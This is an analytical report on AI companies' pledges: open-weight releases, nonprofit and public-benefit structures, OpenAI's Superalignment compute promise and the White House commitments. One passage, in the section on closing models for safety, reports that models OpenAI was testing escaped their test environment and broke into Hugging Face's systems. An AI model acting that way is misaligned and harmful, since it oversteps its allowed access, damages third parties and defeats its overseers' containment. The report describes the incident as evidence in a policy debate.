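Other explanations are possible. Llama had a middling reception, so Meta may have concluded that openness was gaining it little, and Muse was built by a new team with no commitment to the old strategy. Nolan suggests that the renewed interest in open source was partly an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's models had fallen behind. But these are all business reasons too. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta's AI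 chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed. Good performance makes a model more valuable to sell, but it does not by itself show that the model is dangerous.

Meta's 2024 commitment counts as amended with notice, because Zuckerberg announced the caveats eight months before the company closed its best model. Meta kept the August 2026 promise to open version 1.2, but this did not test the promise under competitive pressure, because Meta was already selling a much better model and gave up little by opening this one.

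### Challengers in China and France

A company that is behind has more to gain from openness and fewer sales to lose. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its research, so it did not depend on selling access. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek would not become closed source. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary lead when technology is changing fast, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. DeepSeek released its R1 model with a detailed paper and a licence that allowed almost any use.

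Other Chinese developers have done the same. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Zhipu released GLM 5.3 in August, both as open-weight models. Riley reports that Kimi K3 scored 85 on one coding test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. Lambert estimates that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection.

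At least one Chinese company has held back its strongest model. Alibaba released many of its Qwen models openly, but in September 2025 it offered the top one, Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it gains customers from free models, but it earns money directly from a closed one. It has not closed every model since then, as Riley counts the later Qwen3.8 among the open models. As of mid-October 2026, Moonshot and Zhipu had published weights for their latest major releases, though outsiders cannot tell whether either has a stronger unannounced model.

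Chinese developers may restrict their license terms before they withhold the weights. Lambert notes that several prominent open-model developers, like Meta, now require large companies to make a separate deal, which gives the developers a share of the income when a host sells access to their models. This lets a developer that needs the money keep publishing weights, but it makes the model less open.

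The French company Mistral moved away from openness with its strongest models and later returned to it. It made its name in 2023 by giving away small, capable models under the Apache licence. In February 2024 it launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, as a closed product sold through its own service and Microsoft's cloud. In December 2025 it released its new flagship, Mistral Large 3, under the Apache licence. By then the Chinese developers were giving away strong models, so a closed Mistral model had to compete with free ones. That competition would explain Mistral's return to open licensing, but it does not prove that this was the reason.

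Mistral announced Large 4 in October 2026. Lambert wrote on 17 October that the weights were not yet out. Four days later, Kitson described the model as released and aimed at the open-weight market, but did not mention a download. A short delay between announcement and release does not break a pledge, but a customer who chooses Mistral to run the model on its own computers should wait until the weights are available.

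As a rough rule, this pattern suggests that a company is most likely to stay open while it is trying to catch up or sells something other than its models, and least likely to once it has caught up and starts to charge for its best model. A handful of companies cannot prove the rule, and some of them may have chosen businesses in which openness is profitable because they already believed in openness. Liang's pledge has not yet faced the hardest test, which would come if DeepSeek took a clear lead and its investors wanted a return.

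### The openness letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to American policymakers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by early August. The signatories argue that open weights spread AI through the economy, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They ask the government to pay for shared data and testing tools, give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

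The letter is about what the government should do, so it is not a pledge by its signatories to open anything. A company can sign it while keeping all its own models closed. The later list of signatories, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes Google and OpenAI, which sell access to their best models, and Elastic and Redis, which had both broken promises to keep their own software open.

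OpenAI's signature is particularly weak evidence of a commitment. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI may believe such models are risky but a ban would be worse. However, signing required no sacrifice and put it on the same side as its customers and suppliers. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign.

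Axios argues that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Chip makers and cloud companies gain when there are more models to run, while developers of closed models lose when a free model can replace theirs. The late signatures from Google and OpenAI seem to contradict this only if signing is better evidence of a company's position than what it releases.

### When closing a model is the safer choice

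A company that breaks an openness pledge may be keeping a safety pledge. If a hosted model turns out to help people build weapons, the developer can block the request, close the account or withdraw the model. If the developer has released the weights, it can do none of this to copies already on other people's computers, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes this argument against opening the most capable models. Even the signatories of the July letter concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

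Opening a model is also irreversible, whereas a company can open a closed model at any time. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is unclear, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but a poor reason to keep a model closed forever, because waiting is useful only if the company is learning something that could change its mind.

Supporters of openness reply that closed models are not safe either. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing, and whose weights it had not released, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models blocked its requests on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. The incident supports giving defenders capable open models, but it does not show that they need the most capable ones, or that attackers would gain less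 from those models than defenders would.

Closing one company's model may also achieve little if others soon publish equivalents. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in June 2026. That delay might be long enough to repair critical software before attackers have the same tools. It would help much less with a danger that takes years to prepare for, unless other developers also held back.

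A company with a commercial reason to close a model can use safety as an excuse, so outsiders need evidence that the safety concern is real. The best evidence is a danger threshold that the company published before it built the model, along with test results showing that the model crossed it. Meta's February 2025 framework, for instance, ruled out releasing any model that reached its high risk level. If Meta showed that Muse Wonder had reached that level, which would take more than a general reference to security, keeping the model closed would honor a safety pledge even if it weakened the company's record on openness.

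Meta says Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in the company's current framework, but it published the model's weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". Anyone who found a serious problem in that report would be too late to stop the release.

A company could reconcile the two kinds of pledge by promising to publish each model's weights within, say, twelve months of launch, unless tests show the model has crossed a specified danger threshold. It would have to publish those tests by the same date and repeat them every year while the model stayed closed. The delay would protect most of its sales, because customers pay mainly for the newest model. If the company kept an old model closed without showing it was dangerous, everyone could see it had broken its promise.

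## Testing the legal structure: nonprofit conversions and purpose-bound companies

A company that is free to choose will usually stop being open once openness is no longer profitable, as Meta did with its best models. Some founders try to remove the choice by building a purpose into the company's legal form. They put a nonprofit in charge, register the business as a public benefit corporation, or let people with no financial stake appoint the directors. How much protection this gives depends on what the law requires, who can sue if the company falls short, and who can change the structure.

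### What the law locks in

A nonprofit has directors but no owners, so nobody may take its wealth out as profit. Its directors can sell its assets, but they must get a fair price and spend the proceeds on the charity's purpose or something close to it. For example, a charity that runs a hospital worth $100 million may sell it to a company and spend the money on free clinics, but it may not sell the hospital to its own managers for $40 million.

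The law therefore protects a charity's money better than its work. After a lawful sale, patients are treated at a for-profit hospital, and any promise to run it as a charity has ended.

In the United States, state attorneys general enforce these rules. They can investigate a charity, object to a sale or sue the directors. Patients, users and the general public usually cannot sue, and donors normally can sue only if their gift came with conditions. Attorneys general have small charity departments and often prefer a settlement to a trial, so enforcement depends heavily on how much attention a case attracts.

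A public benefit corporation has owners. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, its directors must balance profit, public purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

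The board must balance interests but need not put any one of them first, so a board that considers safety and then chooses profit has probably done its duty, provided it was well informed, had no personal conflict of interest and did not decide something absurd. Only stockholders can sue over how the board balanced those interests, and in a private company they need at least 2 percent of the shares. Someone harmed by a reckless release would have to sue on other grounds. Holders of a majority of the voting stock can also turn the company back into an ordinary corporation, unless its charter requires a larger vote.

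The public benefit corporation form is more useful to directors who already want to resist a demand for profit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors other than the price.

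Few such companies have gone public, and those that have, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the leading AI developers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the same reporter that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Nonprofits have a longer record of facing that test.

### The health insurers of the 1990s

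Most Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers began as nonprofits with tax advantages and a duty to serve their communities. By the early 1990s they were competing with for-profit insurers that could raise money by selling shares. In 1994 their national association dropped its rule that members must be nonprofits, and a wave of conversions followed.

Blue Cross of California had moved earlier, in 1993, when it put most of its business into a new company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public for some $500 million. It argued that it owed nothing to charity because the nonprofit parent still existed and so had not converted. Consumer groups objected, and the state's regulator eventually insisted on a full settlement. When the conversion was completed in 1996, two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, together received more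 than $3 billion, much of it in WellPoint shares to be sold over time. Health Net, another Californian insurer, had endowed the California Wellness Foundation with $300 million in 1992.

These foundations still pay for health programmes, which is a substantial public benefit, but even a foundation that spends its endowment well may have no say over what the insurer charges. The economist Leemore Dafny studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield conversions in 11 states and found that premiums rose by about 13 percent where the converting insurer had a large share of the market.

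Politicians can also redirect the money from a conversion. When Empire Blue Cross converted in New York in 2002, the state legislature took 95 percent of the nonprofit's value for public spending, much of it on pay for health workers, and left 5 percent for a charitable foundation.

### edX, 2021

Harvard and MIT founded edX in 2012 as a nonprofit that put university courses online, and each committed $30 million. Its main rival, Coursera, was a for-profit company that raised hundreds of millions of dollars when it went public in March 2021. Three months later, the universities announced they would sell edX to 2U, a publicly traded education company, for $800 million. They said edX needed far more investment than a nonprofit could provide.

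The $800 million went to a nonprofit that the universities still led, now called Axim Collaborative, which works on access to education. The nonprofit also kept responsibility for Open edX, the open-source software that ran the courses. 2U agreed to operate edX as a public benefit company and to keep a free way to take courses.

Some professors, who had no vote on the sale of edX to 2U, objected that they had recorded their lectures for a public project, not for a company's shareholders. In July 2024, 2U filed for bankruptcy and its lenders took control, so within three years of the sale edX had an owner that had never dealt with the universities over its mission. The charity's $800 million was safe because 2U had paid in cash. If the universities had accepted 2U shares instead, most of that value would have been lost.

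### The blocked sale of .org, 2020

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes open internet standards, owns the Public Interest Registry, which manages the more than 10 million web addresses ending in .org. Many of them belong to charities. In November 2019 the Society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

The sale would have met the basic rule about charitable assets, since the Society would have received the whole price and could have spent it on its mission. But .org users were alarmed by how the future owner might behave. Ethos planned to put $360 million of debt on the registry, which would have had to earn enough to repay it. Months earlier, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system, had lifted the limit on .org prices. Critics also feared that an owner seeking income might suspend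 charities' websites when governments or companies complained.

Ethos responded by promising to limit price rises to an average of 10 percent a year for eight years, set up a council with a veto over some policies, and turn the registry into a public benefit company. Under the proposed limit, the price could still more than double over the eight years.

ICANN refused to consent to the sale on 30 April 2020. It objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that had to serve its investors, and to the debt involved. Two weeks earlier, California's attorney general had urged ICANN to reject the sale and reminded it that he supervised it because it was a Californian charity.

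The sale failed because ICANN's contract with the registry required its consent to a change of control. ICANN had no financial interest in the sale price, and it could refuse before the deal closed, when nothing had to be undone. It might well have consented if the attorney general had not sent a letter and hundreds of nonprofits had not protested for months, and the contract would then have made little difference. The registry's nonprofit status counts as kept under strain, though its owner wanted to sell. At edX, by contrast, the sellers themselves decided whether to approve the sale.

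### OpenAI: a nonprofit takes investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledged donations, but only a fraction arrived. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI declared that it did not exist for anyone's private gain and qualified its promise of openness.

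In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

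Unlike the competitor clauses in later safety frameworks, this one would require OpenAI to stop competing, which makes it one of the most demanding promises any AI company has made. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close and careful enough to deserve help, and it has strong commercial reasons to answer no. By the end of 2025 it had not invoked the clause, although several competitors had models about as good as its own, and no outsider could prove that it should have. The promise is untested and, because of its wording, may remain so.

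OpenAI's leaders soon concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed. In March 2019 they created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

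### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The board had six members, including Altman, and four of them made the decision. They clearly had the legal right to do so. They had no duty to maximise profit, and investors had no vote.

Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

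A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The episode still shows how weak a board's power to dismiss a chief executive may be, because most of OpenAI's value lay in people who could move to Microsoft. Their threat to leave defeated the board that was supposed to protect the mission, whereas the departure of Redis's outside contributors hurt a company that had broken its promise.

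### The conversion plan and its revision

By late 2024, investors wanted OpenAI to become an ordinary company. In October it raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. On 27 December it published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own affairs. The nonprofit would receive shares, valued by independent advisers, and spend the income on health, education and science.

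As with the health insurers, the charity would become rich but lose control. Former employees, other charities and legal scholars argued that no sum could compensate for that loss, because OpenAI had set up the nonprofit to control a powerful technology, not to make grants. In February 2025, Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected it, but the bid made it harder to argue that the nonprofit's position was worth much less.

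On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all, following talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI still planned to end the limits on investors' returns. Delay favored the attorneys general. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. A long lawsuit could have cost OpenAI the other $20 billion, even if it won.

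The two states let the recapitalisation go ahead on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent in the new public benefit corporation, and that stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Recapitalisation of October 2025 |
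|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | Nonprofit's board | The company's own board, answering to its shareholders | Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the investors' limits | Shares, at a value set by advisers | About 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Limit on investors' returns | 100 times for the first investors | None | None |

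Whether a 26 percent share fairly compensated the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As an invented example, suppose the old limits let investors take the first $100 billion and gave the nonprofit the rest. If the company eventually paid out $80 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms but would receive about $21 billion with a 26 percent share. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $900 billion under the old terms but would now receive $260 billion, plus whatever its right to extra shares brought in. OpenAI had designed the limits for very large payouts like the second.

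The conditions on OpenAI's conduct are stricter than Delaware's requirements for other public benefit corporations. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a director of the company. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

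This arrangement has two weak points. Almost every decision to release a model involves both safety and money, and the directors normally decide whether to treat it as a question of one or the other. The Foundation and the company also had nearly the same directors. When the deal closed, the chair of the safety committee was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Delaware required at least two such directors within a year, but even two could be outvoted. The Foundation is unlikely to overrule the company if the same people run both.

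OpenAI's nonprofit control counts as "kept under strain" because the company proposed ending it but then retained it. The limit on investors' returns counts as "amended with notice" because OpenAI announced the change months ahead and had never called the limit permanent.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued to reverse the change, arguing that OpenAI and its leaders had enriched themselves with money given for a charitable purpose. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a victory could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that Musk had donated the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

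On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Musk had three years to sue and filed the federal case in August 2024, so he needed to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the breach before August 2021. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, he argued that the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on profit. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The judge had twice declined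 to end the case on this ground before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

The verdict leaves the main legal question open, so OpenAI cannot cite it as proof that the conversion was proper. It also shows that a time limit favours a company that changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first small step can show little harm, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may miss the deadline. Attorneys general avoid much of this problem by acting before a transaction closes, as they did in 2025. A donor who wants to be able to enforce a purpose should write it into the terms of the gift.

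### The delayed stock offering

A stock offering would put more strain on OpenAI's structure, because new shareholders would expect a return and the share price would show every day how well their investment was doing. In September 2026, Altman ruled out an offering that year. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as happy to work out what safety would require "as a private company". He made the remark public the same day the heads of the largest AI developers endorsed a slower pace.

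Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. In June, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) reported that the company might wait until 2027 because technology shares were so unstable. By December the date had moved to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) adds that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. OpenAI therefore had good financial reasons to wait, which makes the delay weak evidence of restraint, and there is no public sign that the Foundation asked for it.

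Investors could also press OpenAI to loosen the 2025 conditions. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to get a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Such a request would be a more revealing test than the delay, because the two states would have to decide whether to negotiate over conditions they had called essential.

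### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. It is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic explained that this form allows directors to weigh the public interest but leaves them accountable only to stockholders. Its founders thought this was not enough, so in 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees.

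The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that the Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They do not run the company, and they had no vote on the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy.

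A trust can also lose its board majority by leaving a seat unfilled. In early October 2026 the Trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been vacant since May. The six sitting directors were evenly divided between the Trust's choices and the stockholders', and loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

#### How Anthropic can change it

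A large enough majority of stockholders could amend Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The majority required was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful. The trustees and stockholders could also amend the arrangement together. The Trust's designers called the stockholders' power to act alone a failsafe against the trustees, and described the Trust as a modest experiment.

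Some protection against five trustees who choose their own successors is reasonable, but the investors who could remove the Trust were also the people it might need to resist. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders did not know how large a majority was needed to remove the Trust and could not judge how serious the danger was.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, had expected this to put increasing pressure on its legal structure. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company kept about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale. It had reorganised its votes before the sale.

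| Class of share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board; no expiry date |
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders, through a company | 50.1 percent of general votes, including on the other directors |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9 percent of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters only |
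| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote unless the law requires one |

Public investors therefore cannot take over the board, however many shares they buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that these investors will generally not affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote". This removes the obvious danger of a public offering, that shareholders will revolt against expensive safety measures.

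The change moved power to the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* notes that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust can resist outside investors when the founders support it, but it might not be able to resist the founders themselves. The founders and employees own Anthropic shares, so they also gain when the company puts growth ahead of caution. By Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings.

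The founders' share of control lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The Trust's share has no such limit, so its influence could grow as founders leave. The choice of trustees would then matter much more. As of October 2026, the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look well suited to general governance but not to AI safety.

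The offering also made it easier for stockholders to sue over neglect of Anthropic's public purpose. In a listed Delaware company, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty if they hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, 2 percent would have been worth about $28 billion. A foundation or a few wealthy individuals could now bring a case, though they would still have to show that the board's decision was conflicted, uninformed or absurd.

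Before the IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. The amount raised suggests that any discount was manageable, but investors may have bought anyway because they expect the Trust never to cost them much. There is no public record of the Trust overruling Anthropic's management, so it is untested as a restraint.

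### Whether the structures stopped, slowed or priced the change

| Case | Who could refuse | What happened | What charity received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross of California, 1993 to 1996 | State regulator | Conversion went ahead after three years | More than $3 billion |
| edX, 2021 | The sellers' own boards; the attorney general could object | Sale went ahead in five months | $800 million |
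| .org, 2019 to 2020 | ICANN | Sale blocked | Nothing, but the registry stayed nonprofit |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | Two attorneys general | Recapitalisation went ahead after ten months, with the nonprofit still in control | Shares worth about $130 billion |

These structures most reliably secure payment. Money is easy to measure, officials can hire an expert to check the valuation, and a company that expects large profits can afford to pay. The requirement to pay full value may also have deterred some managers from ever proposing a conversion, because it leaves them less to gain. A sale at full price may also leave charity better off than an underfunded nonprofit that is losing to its rivals. The universities made this argument about edX, and it is fair when money can buy what the mission seeks to provide, such as access to education.

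Compensating a nonprofit with money for lost control works badly when the nonprofit exists to control how someone uses a dangerous technology. A foundation with $130 billion could pay for a lot of safety research, but it could not buy back the power to hold back a model's release. The attorneys general seem to have accepted this argument in 2025, since they secured both the money and the control. Their result is much better than the December 2024 plan and is the strongest evidence here that the law can change an AI company's conduct as well as what it pays.

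The delay mattered mainly because of how other people used it. In California, consumer groups used the three years to argue for a full settlement, and .org users had nearly six months to organise. At edX, by contrast, the universities announced the sale after agreeing its terms, so critics had little opportunity to influence it.

Of the four proposals, only the .org sale failed outright, and ICANN, which refused it, was neither the seller nor the buyer. By contrast, the Foundation shares most of its directors with the company it oversees, and Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule the Trust. Either company could add a more independent check by giving a separate organisation, with its own staff and no stake in the company, a contractual veto over changes to the mission or to the powers of the Foundation or Trust. This would slow decisions and carry some risk of an unreasonable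 refusal. Investors would probably ask for a lower share price in return, and the size of the discount would roughly indicate how much they expected the veto to constrain the company.

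## Checking the record: were measurable promises kept?

A right to object to a breach is of little use to someone who cannot tell that one has happened. To check a pledge, an outsider needs a numerical target, a date for checking it, and evidence that does not come only from the company. OpenAI's best-known promise about safety research had a number and a time span, but outsiders still could not tell whether the company had kept it.

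### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over those four years. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models.

Ten months after OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that share. The team got its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning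 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though many people remembered the pledge as a fifth of all its compute. The promised amount stayed fixed while the company grew. As an invented example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would have owed 20 units in total, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If it was using 500 units a year by the fourth year, those 5 units would be 1 percent of its compute that year, while people who misremembered the pledge would have expected 100 units.

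The timetable was equally vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would receive equal shares each year or a token amount for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second arrangement, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule.

OpenAI and its critics also disagreed about what the compute was for. In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent "of its computing resources" to safety research, repeating the common misreading of the pledge. NDTV (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would uphold the promise and that Altman described it as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI told the senators that it had never meant the compute for one team alone.

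OpenAI is partly right, because the 2023 post did say that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the post promised the compute for a single problem, the alignment of superintelligent systems, and said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If ordinary product safety counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met its target without allocating any more compute.

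The pledge counts as lapsed unfulfilled because the team at its centre closed without receiving the promised compute, and OpenAI never withdrew the promise. This classification is provisional because the pledge's four-year term ends in July 2027, and OpenAI could still publish figures that prove its critics wrong.

The people who knew the real figures had a strong reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it. The company later told the senators it would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

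OpenAI could have made the promise checkable by defining which research counted, setting the share of its computing power that research would get each year, and letting an auditor publish the percentage delivered. Rivals could not have worked out from that percentage how many chips the company owned.

### The White House commitments

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 gave outsiders even less to measure. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments themselves. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. They scored 16 companies, including Apple, which had signed in July 2024.

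| Commitment | Indicators | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Share safety information | 4 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with government |
| Protect model weights | 3 | Average 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average 34%; 8 companies scored zero |
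| Mark AI-made audio and images | 4 | Average 92%; 14 companies got full marks |
| Report capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | All 16 companies reported capabilities |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent in the paper's first version and 52 in the published one. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so the gap probably reflects the companies' existing practices more than the time they had.

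Protection of model weights was the weakest area. No company earned all three points, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Some of the zero scores are not very informative, because several signatories hardly develop models of their own. Companies also have a good reason to keep security arrangements secret. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

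The high score for marking AI-made content is somewhat inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Meta's zero for protecting weights therefore means the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps regardless of contrary behaviour. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

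Two of the researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. When wording is this ambiguous, a company can often find a reading that it satisfies.

The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that never released such a model could have said it had no obligations under it. The White House closed most of this gap in September by measuring each company against its own best model.

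The scores also can't separate the effect of the pledge from what companies would have done anyway. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but it would have done so to sell them. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each commitment. OpenAI (2025) issued an update of this kind before an AI summit in Paris, listing outside testers, rewards for finding flaws, and an invitation for safety researchers to apply for early access to new models. Outsiders can follow up on the items in such a list, but the company decides what to include.

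### The Seoul deadline

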